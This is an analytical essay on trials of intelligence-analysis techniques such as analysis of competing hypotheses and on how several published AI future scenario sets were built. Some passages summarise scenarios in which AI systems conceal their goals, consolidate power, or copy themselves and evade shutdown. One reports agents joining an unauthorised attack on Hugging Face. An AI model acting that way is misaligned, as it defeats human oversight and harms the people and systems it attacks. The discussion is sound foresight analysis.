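Most trials of structured techniques concern the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer designed to counter confirmation bias. Analysts use ACH to decide which explanation fits the evidence, not to explore futures. Suppose an analyst wants to know why an AI company has stopped releasing its best models. She lists the possible explanations as the columns of a table: the company is hiding a lead, its newest model failed a safety test, or it has run short of chips. The rows contain the evidence, such as the company's continued purchases of chips.

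She then works across each row, rating the evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent with the explanation) to +2 (highly consistent). She removes evidence that fits every explanation equally well and adds up only the negative ratings. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first. Heuer reasoned that evidence consistent with an analyst's favourite explanation often fits its rivals too, so analysts learn more by looking for evidence against each one. Last, she tests whether the conclusion depends on a few doubtful items and names indicators to watch for in future.

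Mandel and his colleagues object that the scoring discards useful information. Suppose five pieces of evidence rate one explanation 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The technique ranks the second explanation higher, despite its weaker support, because only the negative ratings count. The method also has no step for prior probabilities, which Bayes' rule requires.

Early trials were small. In 2000 the Joint Military Intelligence College published Robert Folker's study of structured hypothesis testing among analysts at American military intelligence centres. According to Artner and colleagues, the method markedly improved accuracy in one of two controlled experiments and had little effect in the other.

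Brant Cheikes and three colleagues at the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, tested ACH in 2004. It reduced confirmation bias only among participants without a professional intelligence background. The same four researchers reported the same pattern in a 2008 journal article, apparently from the same experiment, so the two should not count as separate support. The experiment had 24 participants, who saw evidence in stages, and the researchers measured whether those who already favoured one explanation interpreted later evidence as supporting it. Dhami and colleagues note that the experienced analysts showed less bias to begin with, so the technique had less to correct. ACH also did not appear to make participants more willing to switch explanations.

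Other researchers had no suitable comparison group. In a 2008 experiment, nine groups of three students all used a version of ACH for teams. Every group showed confirmation bias, but it was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. This is some evidence that the choice of participants matters as well as the procedure, although nine groups are too few to show how much. Another team compared ACH with two other techniques among 27 junior engineers and found no consistent advantage.

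Researchers have also tested a simpler contrarian method, in which one member of a group plays devil's advocate. Artner and colleagues report that this does not necessarily lead people to re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes makes them more confident in the view they already preferred.

### Fifty British analysts and four invented tribes

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami ran the most informative trial, which tested 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. The analysts were on average 28 years old and had been in the job for 14 months. Half were randomly assigned to take a half-day ACH course and then use the technique on a problem. The others solved the same problem however they liked and took the course afterwards. Dhami, Belton and Mandel later studied the written work of the same 50 people, so the two papers describe one experiment.

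The problem concerned a captured man from an invented region with four tribes. Acanda made up 5% of the population, Bango 20%, Conda 30% and Dengo 45%. The analysts received 12 facts about the man and the percentage of each tribe that shared each characteristic. For example, he was under 40, which was true of 90% of Conda and Dengo but 10% of the other two tribes. The researchers used Bayes' rule, treating the facts as independent, to calculate the probability that he belonged to each tribe. The results were 46% for Conda, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

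An analyst who did the same calculation but treated the tribes as equally large would rank Acanda first at about 36%, ahead of Conda at 33%, although Acanda is the least likely of the four.

| Measure | ACH group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
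| Used the tribes' sizes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered all 12 facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Correlation between ratings of the facts' usefulness and their real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Conclusion matched the analyst's own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The average error is the typical gap between an analyst's probability and the correct one. It was slightly larger in the ACH group, but a difference of that size would appear about one time in seven if the technique had no effect. Its plausible effect ranges from lowering the error by 0.02 to raising it by 0.11. The trial therefore doesn't prove that ACH does harm, but it makes a substantial benefit on this problem unlikely.

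The analysts also clearly showed the unpacking effect. When they estimated the chance that the man came from a friendly tribe and the chance that he came from a hostile one, the two answers added up to about 95% in the ACH group and 98% in the comparison group. When the same people judged the four tribes separately, the totals rose to 177% and 154%. The difference between the groups' totals could have arisen by chance, but ACH evidently did not prevent the effect.

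ACH did make analysts much better at recognising which facts were useful. But among analysts who used it, judging the facts well had almost no connection with giving accurate probabilities, whereas in the comparison group, analysts who judged the facts well also tended to give more accurate probabilities. Mandel and colleagues speculate that working across the table one fact at a time helps analysts judge each fact but not combine the facts into a view of each tribe.

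Many analysts also didn't follow the method. Only five of the 25 in the ACH group relied solely on the evidence against each tribe, as the course had taught, while 19 added up the evidence for and against. Adding up both was sensible, because it used information that the official rule discards. The trial therefore measured what recently trained analysts do when they try to use ACH, which is what an agency gets in practice, more than how the method would perform if followed exactly.

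Defenders of ACH can reasonably object that analysts working on real intelligence problems rarely receive exact percentages or a complete list of possible answers. Both research teams reply that they see no reason to expect a technique that failed on an easy problem to succeed on a harder one. That reply is weaker than it seems, because ACH is partly meant to make analysts think of explanations they would have missed. This problem supplied all four explanations, and almost everyone in both groups listed them, so the technique could not show any benefit there. The analysts also worked alone, whereas Heuer thought ACH especially useful for helping colleagues understand their disagreements.

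### Correcting the numbers afterwards

The clearest gains in the experiment came from arithmetic that the researchers did after the analysts had finished. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to the closest set that added up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. They then averaged the adjusted probabilities of all 50 analysts.

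| Estimate | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.33 |
| The analysts' original probabilities | 0.23 |
| Random numbers, adjusted to add up to 100% | 0.21 |
| The analysts' probabilities, adjusted to add up to 100% | 0.15 |
| The analysts' probabilities, divided by their total | 0.13 |
| 25% for every tribe | 0.13 |
| The analysts' adjusted probabilities, averaged over all 50 | 0.09 |

The adjustment cut the analysts' error by 35%, and averaging brought the total reduction to 61%. Dividing by the total, the simpler method from the earlier example of four futures, did slightly better than the adjustment. The researchers warn that this comparison rests on a single problem, so it can't show which method is better in general.

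The line for 25% is not from the paper but can be calculated from the correct answers. Someone who ignored all the evidence and gave every tribe the same chance would have been more accurate than the typical analyst, even after the adjustment. Much of the improvement therefore came from pulling exaggerated numbers towards 25%. Averaging random numbers also gives about 25% for each tribe, and the researchers found that it reduced error by a similar amount.

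But the analysts' average estimate was still more accurate than assigning 25% to every tribe, and it ranked the tribes more accurately as the group grew. Random numbers never did this. The analysts collectively knew something about which tribe was more likely, though few of them showed it individually.

Most of the benefit came from small groups. Adding a second and then a third analyst significantly improved the chance of a smaller error, while adding any one person after that did not. An agency that can't spare 50 people for a question could ask three analysts for separate probabilities, adjust them and take the average in a few minutes.

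Mandel and colleagues also tried giving more weight to analysts whose original numbers came closer to adding up correctly. This had improved accuracy in earlier research, but here it did slightly worse than weighting everyone equally. They suspect that the adjustment had already provided the benefit, because this problem supplied all the relevant information, while the problems in earlier research tested what people knew.

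Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner reported similar results from outside the laboratory in 2018. They studied a classified American prediction market in which analysts forecast events and could see the group's combined estimate. The market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than those analysts had made on the same questions by conventional means. The market differed from conventional analysis in several ways, including who took part and what they could see, so the gain can't be credited to averaging alone.

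These findings don't require agencies to abandon structured techniques. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends adding probabilistic forecasting to methods such as scenario planning. None of the experiments described here tested probabilistic forecasting combined with any of the four techniques.

### Biases with opposites, and noise

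Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock made the broadest criticism in *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (2018). They argued that the techniques treat each bias as a fault in one direction. But overconfidence has an opposite, underconfidence, and people who change their minds too little can be taught to change them too much. An agency that warns everyone against overconfidence without first measuring their confidence can't know whether the warning will reduce errors or cause them.

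This is a serious possibility because some intelligence analysts are already underconfident. In a 2014 study, Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The analysts were good at telling what would happen from what would not, but they expressed more doubt than their record justified, especially on harder questions and those that mattered more to policy. Making the probabilities more extreme removed much of this underconfidence.

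Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst gives each of a set of events an 80% chance, and 90% of them happen. If her error on each event is the squared gap between her probability and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if it doesn't), her average error is 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.8², or 0.10. If a course on overconfidence persuades her to say 70% instead, she will sound more careful, but her average error will rise to 0.13. Raising her estimate to 90% would reduce it to 0.09.

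The evidence on overconfidence still counts despite the Canadian result, which comes from one country's analysts and from forecasts they chose to publish after review. Reviewers may have encouraged caution. An agency would need a record of its own analysts' forecasts to know which correction they need. With that record, it could also adjust their probabilities without asking them to think differently.

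Chang and his colleagues' other criticism concerns noise, meaning random differences between judgements that should be the same. The techniques break a problem into many small judgements on the theory that each is easier to make. But each is also another chance to be inconsistent, and Chang's group noted that nobody had tested whether breaking up a problem adds or removes noise.

Mandel and colleagues show how this could happen in ACH. Three analysts agree that five pieces of evidence count weakly against explanation A and that three count more strongly against explanation B. All three give A a score of −5. One analyst readily uses the harshest rating and gives B −6, another gives it −5, and the last reserves −2 for extreme cases and gives it −3. They agree about the evidence, but one ranks A first, one has a tie and one ranks B first. (The paper prints the two opposed rankings the wrong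 way round.)

Dhami and colleagues found signs of this in the 50 analysts' work. Only one of the 25 people using ACH applied a scoring rule consistently to all the evidence, compared with four of the nine in the comparison group whose consistency the researchers could judge. Twenty of the 25 also ended with ties between tribes, because the five-point scale was too coarse to separate them. Four of the five analysts who scored consistently chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the 29 who didn't. These groups are far too small for a precise estimate, and more careful people may be more consistent and more accurate.

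The criticism also applies to the four techniques. When scoring drivers, two analysts could agree about computing power, yet one might give it a 3 and the other a 4. In a cone, each person decides what counts as a plausible change to an assumption. Multiplying or combining such judgements can turn small differences in how people use a scale into different sets of futures.

### The evidence in favour

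Stephen Coulthart's *An evidence-based evaluation of 12 core structured analytic techniques* (2017) was more favourable, concluding that ACH was effective and had "a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues call this unwarranted, because the trials available at the time were small, often lacked proper comparison groups and almost never measured accuracy. The MITRE experiment found a benefit only for people without intelligence experience, so it doesn't seem to support such confidence about professional analysts. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, which also covers 12 core techniques and draws on interviews, is more cautious and describes its evaluation as "a modest attempt".

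The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Reviewers who count a reduction in confirmation bias as a benefit will find more in the techniques' favour than those who count only more accurate answers. Less confirmation bias should lead to better answers, but the tribe experiment shows that analysts can improve at an intermediate step, such as recognising useful evidence, without reaching more accurate answers.

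The best evidence for breadth comes from finished intelligence. Artner and colleagues reviewed 63 papers and looked for structured techniques in them.

| Sample | Papers | Papers using a technique | What they used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 | Alternative scenarios (3), a key assumptions check, a debate between two teams, a set of indicators |
| National Intelligence Council papers from July 2014 | 14 | 2, plus 2 that included one only in a box or appendix | A scenario exercise, a what-if analysis |
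| CIA and DIA papers on four issues from 2013 | 20 | 8 | Alternative scenarios (5), group brainstorming, indicators, historical comparisons |

About a quarter of the 63 papers (16 to 18, depending on whether the box and the appendix count) used a technique, nearly ten years after Congress passed the reform law. Unlike the laboratory trials, the sample includes the techniques relevant to exploring AI futures, and scenarios were the most common.

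Papers written without the techniques mostly described one outcome and assumed that present trends would continue. Artner and colleagues thought the papers that used techniques had more sophisticated analysis because they covered a broader range of outcomes. They also judged many papers without techniques incisive, and found that both kinds did a mixed but generally successful job of meeting official standards.

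Artner and colleagues say their sample was too small to represent American intelligence as a whole. They also note that a reviewer can't always tell whether an analyst used a technique the paper doesn't mention, or would have reached the same conclusion without it. They did not examine accuracy, which would have required reviewers to know how each question had turned out.

Part of the advantage also follows by definition, because a paper that uses alternative scenarios will always beat a paper without alternatives on a standard for including them. The review shows that the techniques produce the form of analysis that Directive 203 requires, but not whether the extra possibilities included what later happened.

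### The defence that accuracy isn't the aim

Supporters of the techniques can respond to the accuracy trials by citing Heuer and Pherson's point that scenarios aren't predictions. Artner and colleagues compare analysts who work this way to football scouts, who help a coach understand and beat the opposing team and don't forecast the score. On this view, a technique succeeds if it widens the range of possibilities considered and lets readers see how the analyst reached her conclusion.

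Considering a broad range of futures is a reasonable aim, and the scenario experiments don't show otherwise. Tetlock's foxes became worse at assigning probabilities, but they may still have understood more ways Canada's future could unfold. This defence of scenarios fails only when people use them to judge how likely each future is. If scenarios make every future seem likely, planners can't tell which ones to prepare for.

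The transparency defence depends on analysts reasoning the way their tables show. In the British experiment, nine of the 25 people using ACH reached a conclusion that did not match their own table, so a reader checking the table would have followed reasoning that didn't lead to the answer. Analysts in the comparison group chose their own methods, and all 16 whose work the researchers could check reached conclusions consistent with it. Their own methods were presumably easier for them to follow.

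The scenario papers had a similar weakness. In the sample from 2013, most did not explain how the analysts had developed the scenarios, and most lacked concrete indicators for telling which scenario was becoming more likely. Readers could see several futures but not why the analysts had chosen them over others. An agency could fix much of this by publishing the list of rejected drivers, or by checking that each conclusion follows from the reasoning shown with it.

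In 2010 Heuer told intelligence educators that he would be inclined to ignore a test of ACH that did not replicate how agencies use it, and would trust common sense about its value. His concern about realism was fair, because the trials are artificial. But it also seemed like common sense that scenario exercises would cure overconfidence, and Tetlock's experiments showed that they could reduce accuracy. Imperfect tests are therefore not a reason to assume that an untested technique works.

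### How much carries over to AGI

Rescaling and averaging don't require a record of past AGI forecasts, so analysts can use them on estimates for AGI as easily as on estimates for tribes, although averaging leaves any error that all the forecasters share. Making probabilities more extreme requires a record of resolved forecasts showing that the forecasters were underconfident, and nobody has such a record for AGI. This correction improved Canadian intelligence forecasts, but it could make AGI forecasts worse if the forecasters are overconfident.

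The results of the ACH trials apply mainly to questions about the present, such as whether a company is hiding a more capable model, because somebody already knows the answer, as in the tribe problem. They apply less well to questions about when AGI will arrive or who will control it in 2028, because there may be no complete list of possibilities and nobody can say how likely each piece of evidence would be under each one.

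The best evidence on long-range forecasting comes from political questions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, revisited predictions about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. Forecasters answered the questions in 1988 and 1997, and some could be fully scored only in 2022 (*Long range subjective probability*, an earlier version of the study). Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also declined faster on subjects where expertise had given no advantage over shorter periods.

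This is a reason to check how well AI experts forecast the next year or two. If they do no better than informed outsiders, their judgements about the 2040s deserve less weight. Any advantage they do show may last, as it did for nuclear weapons, but that comparison is generous to AGI forecasters because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, have known antecedents and rarely produce surprises. Someone who predicted no change in a country's borders would usually have been right. AI capability changes within months, and there is no earlier case of AGI to study.

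Before AGI questions are resolved, an agency can check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another. This may be useful, since Mandel and colleagues report that elite forecasters of world politics tend to be more consistent than ordinary forecasters, even on unrelated problems. But the tribe experiment gave no support for trusting consistent analysts more than others once everyone's probabilities had been adjusted, and a forecaster whose probabilities for AGI are perfectly consistent can still be wrong by decades about when it arrives.

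## How far published AI scenarios record their authors' assumptions

Some teams that publish AI scenarios explain how they cut a long list of possible futures down to a handful, which also helps show how much of the result comes from the procedure and how much from the people running it. Three of these accounts are unusually detailed. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how British officials built one set in 2023 and replaced it in June 2026. The Centre for Future Generations has published the method behind the five scenarios that Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) tell year by year in *Advanced AI*. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and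 cabinet.

The table sets them beside the earlier sets from the National Intelligence University, RAND, and Sullivan and Feldman.

| Set | Drivers | Futures | Does AI progress stall? | AGI within about five years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence University, 2022 | 14, covering technology, competition and control | 4 | In one, AI stays about as capable as in 2022 | No date that close; the earliest window is "under 20 years" |
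| British government, 2023 (published April 2025) | 5: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; use; geopolitics | 5 | AI disappoints in one | Advanced AI by 2030, seven years ahead |
| RAND, 2025 | 2: number of leading actors; outcome for the US and its rivals | 8 | No, but people or a war halt it in two | Assumes AGI, without a date |
| Centre for Future Generations, July 2025 | 9 yes-or-no conditions | 5, with alternative endings | Yes, in *The Plateau* | Close to it: in one ending, AI systems try to consolidate power from 2031 |
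| Cass-Beggs and da Mota, workshop March 2025, report 2026 | 3: capability, controllability, number of leading actors | 5 | Yes, in *AI Stall* | Yes, superintelligence by 2030 in three |
| Sullivan and Feldman, January 2026 | 3: limits to progress, ease of copying, whether China is racing | 8 | AI reaches limits in four | Superintelligence in four, without a date |
| Government Office for Science, June 2026 | 6: capability, distribution, security, adoption, labour displacement, global cooperation | 5 | No, but it slows after 2028 in two | Yes, by 2030 in three |

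The scenarios' dates have moved with expert opinion. In 2022 the most alarming scenario put advanced AI before 2042, and by 2026 British officials were describing it in scenarios for 2029. The 2029 date also depends on how the officials define AGI, a term they use sparingly. They define it as human-level performance or better across most cognitive tasks, and AI reaches that level in three of their five scenarios.

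### How British officials built the 2023 set

The Government Office for Science combined expert workshops with morphological analysis and drew on more than 70 experts. It chose the five drivers it judged both highly important and highly uncertain, then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each in 2030.

Five drivers with two outcomes each make 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against the others and discarded the combinations whose outcomes did not fit together, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. These became *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, *AI Wild West*, *AI Disappoints* and *AI on a Knife Edge*.

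Checking for contradictions could not have singled out those five futures. There are 1,287 ways to choose five futures from 13, so the vote decided most of what ministers eventually read. Voting for a diverse set makes sense if the aim is to broaden people's thinking, but it makes a future that only one or two experts consider worth studying less likely to be chosen.

### What changed in June 2026

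The office updated the scenarios with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems. It cited rapid advances in AI, growing investment and use, and a new geopolitical landscape. In January 2025 DeepSeek had released a system it had trained for far less than its Western competitors spent on theirs, and American policy had shifted from safety towards growth.

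The officials reviewed the five drivers and decided these still captured the main uncertainties. In response to reviewers, they separated the effect on jobs from the amount of use, making six drivers, and moved constraints such as chip supply under capability. They rewrote the evidence and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every driver.

| 2023 scenario | Nearest 2026 scenario | Main changes to the scores |
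|---|---|---|
| *AI Disappoints* | *Slow Burn* | Adoption from 2 to 1 |
| *AI Wild West* | *Open Frontier* | Capability from 3 to 1 |
| *AI Disrupts the Workforce* | *Transformation Economy* | Adoption from 3 to 5 |
| *AI on a Knife Edge*, with parts of *Unpredictable Advanced AI* | *Take-Off* | Safety from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| None | *Augmented Growth* | New: capable AI, strong security, and people kept involved in most work |

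Six drivers with five possible scores each allow 15,625 combinations. The office says it used the same method as before, but it describes no second round of elimination and voting. It rewrote four scenarios around familiar themes and added *Augmented Growth* to balance the risks with more opportunities. So the 2023 vote still shapes the 2026 scenarios, although most of what the experts who voted knew about AI is out of date.

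Some scores also changed because the office reconsidered what a score should mean. In the scenario about the most advanced AI, the office lowered the safety score from 4 to 1 to reflect the scenario's themes more accurately. AI systems that conceal their goals can look safe to the people in the story while being very unsafe, so a safety score could describe either how safe the systems seem or how safe they are.

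### Had 2026 fallen inside the earlier set?

Both British sets of scenarios describe 2030, so neither can be shown wrong yet. The choice of drivers has held up well. DeepSeek's release was a large change in access to AI, which officials had chosen as a driver more than a year earlier, and the *AI Wild West* scenario already described powerful systems being widely available.

The range of capability has held up less well. The office replaced *AI Disappoints*, the lowest of the five futures, explaining that AI was now unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if its highest abilities took longer to arrive. It raised the minimum capability in the new set, where the lowest score represents AI "substantially more capable" than that of 2026.

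Their first key finding, that AI capabilities will continue to increase, is therefore circular. The research behind the scenarios may support it, but the scenarios can't, because the scoring rule had already excluded every future in which capabilities do not increase.

The middle of the range is uncertain too, because the office cites two very different trends. In one chapter, the time horizon of leading models rises from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. In an annex, it doubles about every seven months, which would have raised it to only about 40 minutes by February 2026. The scenarios are meant to show progress slowing, continuing or taking off "based on current trends", so a reader needs to know which trend. In the slowest trajectory, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that would take an expert days. METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon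 was already two working days in the spring of 2026, so on this one measure AI had nearly reached the slowest trajectory's 2030 level before the report came out. The office rightly cautions that such tests cover well-defined, checkable work at partial reliability, and its slow trajectory includes other gains, such as better teamwork between AI agents.

The set also leaves out rapidly improving AI that organisations are slow to use, a combination that looks a lot like 2026. All three futures with human-level AI or better score 4 or 5 for adoption. Yet the office reports that only about one British firm in four uses AI, and that fewer than a third of the employees in those firms do. If this combination lasted until 2030, the result would match none of the five scenarios. The office acknowledges this possibility in its section on limitations.

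The attack on Hugging Face came a month after *Open Frontier* was published. In the scenario, rogue AI systems coordinate huge numbers of copies of themselves and evade shutdown, which reasonably matches hundreds of agents joining an unauthorised attack. But the scenario is about freely downloadable models that lack safeguards, whereas the real agents belonged to a leading company that was testing them. As with RAND's exercises, the officials described the event more accurately than how it came about.

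The set will also be hard to score in 2030, because the office says the real future will include elements from each scenario and may pass from one to another. If any mixture counts, almost no outcome could fall outside the set. An analyst could avoid this by writing down now which combinations of scores she would count as a miss.

Users can narrow the range further. When the Department of Health and Social Care applied the 2026 scenarios to its own work, it assumed high AI capability as a baseline and so used only the three futures with the most advanced AI. This left out *Slow Burn*, in which public opposition discourages hospitals from using AI, although that is the future most likely to disrupt a health plan built around AI. The department made this choice before it interviewed clinicians, regulators and academics about whether its scenarios were credible and complete.

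### How the Centre for Future Generations reached five

The Centre for Future Generations worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. It started with 25 parameters, of which its published lists name only 22, and kept nine that it judged relevant to major decisions and as independent of one another as possible. The nine include whether AI can speed up AI research threefold, whether anyone has a reliable way to make advanced AI share its developer's goals, whether one developer is a year ahead, and whether at least 20 countries or regions sign a binding safety agreement.

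The team dropped the other parameters as causes or consequences of the nine it kept. The dropped causes include a global recession, a public backlash and a Chinese move against Taiwan. The dropped consequences include mass unemployment and the number of people using AI. This keeps the list short, but it assumes that jobs and use follow from capability. British officials had treated them as separate drivers because they might not follow from it.

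Nine yes-or-no conditions make 512 combinations. The team looked for pairs and triplets of conditions that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and published four examples. Excluding all four would remove 302 combinations and leave 210.

The rules contain a lot of opinion. One excludes an arms race between the United States and China unless AI has automated AI research, because the team thought governments would not otherwise make AI a national security priority. But governments could also race out of fear, before anyone knew whether automation would work. Another rule excludes worlds in which AI has not automated research and the problem of shared goals is unsolved. Read literally, this rule excludes the world of 2025. The team reasoned that the problem matters less when AI is weaker, so it probably meant that such worlds didn't need a separate scenario.

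The most revealing exclusion concerns powerful models that anyone can download. The team left out the futures in which people have such models and do not misuse them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more to policymakers. A reader who counts scenarios would therefore overestimate how often open models lead to disaster. (The notation printed beside this rule describes the opposite combination, in which safeguards fail.)

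The team grouped what remained into about ten stories to keep the number manageable for readers. It then sent drafts to 20 experts from research organisations, universities and government, excluding people with direct ties to industry. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but the experts' comments led it to add an ending in which the great powers remain divided and avoid war. It also wrote a new ending for its fastest scenario after DeepSeek and other Chinese developers released competitive open models.

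The finished scenarios are *The Plateau*, *Big AI*, *Diplomacy*, *Arms Race* and *Takeoff*. Özcan and colleagues place them on axes of speed and concentration, but only as a rough guide, since neither axis is precisely defined. The concentration axis thus summarizes finished stories, which makes it weaker evidence than an axis chosen at the start. The team also picked growth rates for computing power to suit each story, from 2.5-fold a year in *The Plateau* to 3.5-fold in *Takeoff*, so the charts of computing power illustrate the stories but cannot be used to test them.

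Because the stories have dates, readers can compare them with events. *The Plateau* has coding agents becoming routine for software teams by mid-2026, which was a fair expectation. It also has American investment stalling by 2026, but British officials report that outside funding for AI companies rose by more than 200% in 2025. Progress could still level off later for the reasons Özcan and colleagues give, such as a shortage of good training data, but readers can see that the stall it describes has not begun on time. The British scenarios do not allow this kind of comparison.

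### What the Canadian workshop concluded

About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The meeting's main finding was that governments must prepare for the full range of AI futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota add that addressing the worst risks would probably require cooperation between rival powers. They also recommend that nobody develop AGI until the risk has been judged tolerable through a legitimate process.

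The organisers had sent participants a background paper with the scenarios before the meeting. It combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers into 30 futures, from which the organisers chose five. In *AI Stall*, there is almost no further progress. In *Precarious Precipice*, AI is highly capable but short of AGI. Several actors control superintelligence in *Hypercompetition*, only one does in *Hyperpower*, and nobody does in *Rogue ASI* (artificial superintelligence).

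They deliberately favoured extreme futures, which they considered harder to handle and more neglected. That is a good reason to spend a workshop on them, but three of the five scenarios contained superintelligence by 2030, so participants were bound to discuss preparing for it. The participants' conclusion helps show what officials think superintelligence would require of governments. It is much weaker evidence that they expect superintelligence by 2030, because nobody reports their estimates from before or after the meeting. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance would make ignoring it irresponsible, which is a reason to prepare that does not depend on the workshop.

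When the organisers chose the five scenarios, they also left out a future that now looks important, in which AI below the level of AGI is uncontrollable. They thought weaker systems would be easier to control, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were roughly of this uncontrollable kind. *Precarious Precipice* does mention that people might lose control of AI agents, but as a danger in a world where control mostly works.

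### Shared drivers and shared circles

The three teams chose similar drivers, with one clear difference.

| Driver | British officials, 2026 | Centre for Future Generations | Canadian workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Capability | Useful agents; automated AI research | Capability |
| Who leads, and how widely models spread | Distribution and model access | Front-runner; American lead; open models | Number of leading actors |
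| Human control of AI | Security | Shared goals; safeguards against misuse | Controllability |
| Rivalry and cooperation | Global cooperation | Arms race; safety agreement | Not a driver, but central to the advice |
| Use of AI and effects on jobs | Two separate drivers | Dropped as consequences | Listed among other variables |

The scenario sets may use similar drivers because those drivers really do shape the future of AI. British officials chose theirs in 2023, before most of the other sets existed, and several of those drivers then changed significantly. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025, and the gap between open and closed models narrowed. When a driver changes and has visible effects, there is some evidence for it beyond the opinions of the people who chose it.

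However, the teams were not independent. The 20 experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations included Cass-Beggs and da Mota, as well as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Hamish Hobbs, both of whom British officials thanked for their help with the 2026 set. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also advised the Centre, which used their group's projections as an upper limit for computing power. The Centre's staff met regularly with other scenario writers in an informal network, where they criticised one another's drafts. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also cite the Centre's scenarios and Kokotajlo's. None of this is improper, and drafts usually improve when knowledgeable people read them, but the same few people influenced several sets.

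Agreement between teams is weaker evidence when they share sources, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a team picks a driver 80% of the time if it really matters and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Three independent teams are then 0.8³ ÷ 0.2³, or 64, times as likely to all pick it if it matters, so a reader who began at even odds should now be about 98% sure that it does. If the three teams share so many sources that they amount to one, their agreement is only four times as likely if the driver matters, and the reader should be 80% sure. The true figure is probably in between, since the teams had different sponsors and disagreed about jobs.

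That disagreement probably comes from the teams' different purposes. A government has to plan for unemployment, whereas the Canadian workshop was about national security. Each team reasonably left out what its readers weren't responsible for, but the Canadian scenarios would therefore give a minister little help with economic planning.

### Futures the authors thought unlikely

The Canadian set does best at including unlikely futures. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the near-total halt in *AI Stall* "highly unrealistic" but keep it to mark the lower limit. They also doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence by 2030, yet they include two futures in which someone does, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. They show those policymakers a reason to worry even if control works, since a single company or leader could then dominate everyone else.

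British officials included only futures they judged plausible and declined to estimate likelihoods, so readers can't tell which of the five, if any, they thought improbable. Only one of the five has AI far beyond experts, and in that future AI escapes control and nations cooperate least. The officials explain that safety measures tend to lag behind capability. They may be right, but the set includes no world in which such systems stay under control. The Centre for Future Generations also decided against attaching likelihoods, because it wanted readers to concentrate on the decisions that could lead to each future.

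A stricter test is whether the procedure led the authors to a future they had not already thought of. In the British and European sets, the combination stage mainly eliminated futures. The new ones came from the British wish for a more balanced set, from experts who doubted that an arms race must end in war, and from the arrival of DeepSeek. Morphological analysis can only combine the outcomes that its authors list. It may still help by making them give a reason for each future they discard, and outsiders can object to the Centre's reasons because it published them.

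### What intelligence agencies have published

Agencies publish far more about present threats from AI than about its possible futures. The British set cites a 2025 assessment of how AI will affect cyber threats up to 2027, published by the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite a 2024 publication by Canada's equivalent agency on how criminals and states use existing AI. The American agencies' *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025 judged that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. This judgement concerns China's intentions, not how capable AI will become or who will control it.

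*Global Trends 2040*, which the US National Intelligence Council released in 2021, describes five futures for the world as a whole, with technology as one of the forces behind them. In August 2025 ODNI announced that it would close the group responsible for the series, saying that a draft of the next edition had broken its tradecraft standards.

That draft shows why agencies' lack of published AI scenarios is poor evidence that they have none. So does the RAND review of 63 intelligence papers, several of which contained alternative scenarios, though the public knows only how many. Agencies would probably keep any AI scenarios secret, because rivals could learn from the choice of drivers and indicators what the agencies were watching. Outsiders should therefore expect to see few or no scenarios from agencies, whether or not they exist. Officials from the security services took part in the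 Canadian workshop, and Britain's Ministry of Defence and Home Office contributed to the 2026 scenarios, so they have at least worked with the public ones.

### Language models as scenario writers

Language models can generate many scenarios quickly, but evidence from related tasks suggests that they may widen the range of ideas for one user while narrowing it across many. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) let some short-story writers take ideas from a language model. Readers rated those stories as more creative, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with, but the stories resembled one another more than those of unaided writers did.

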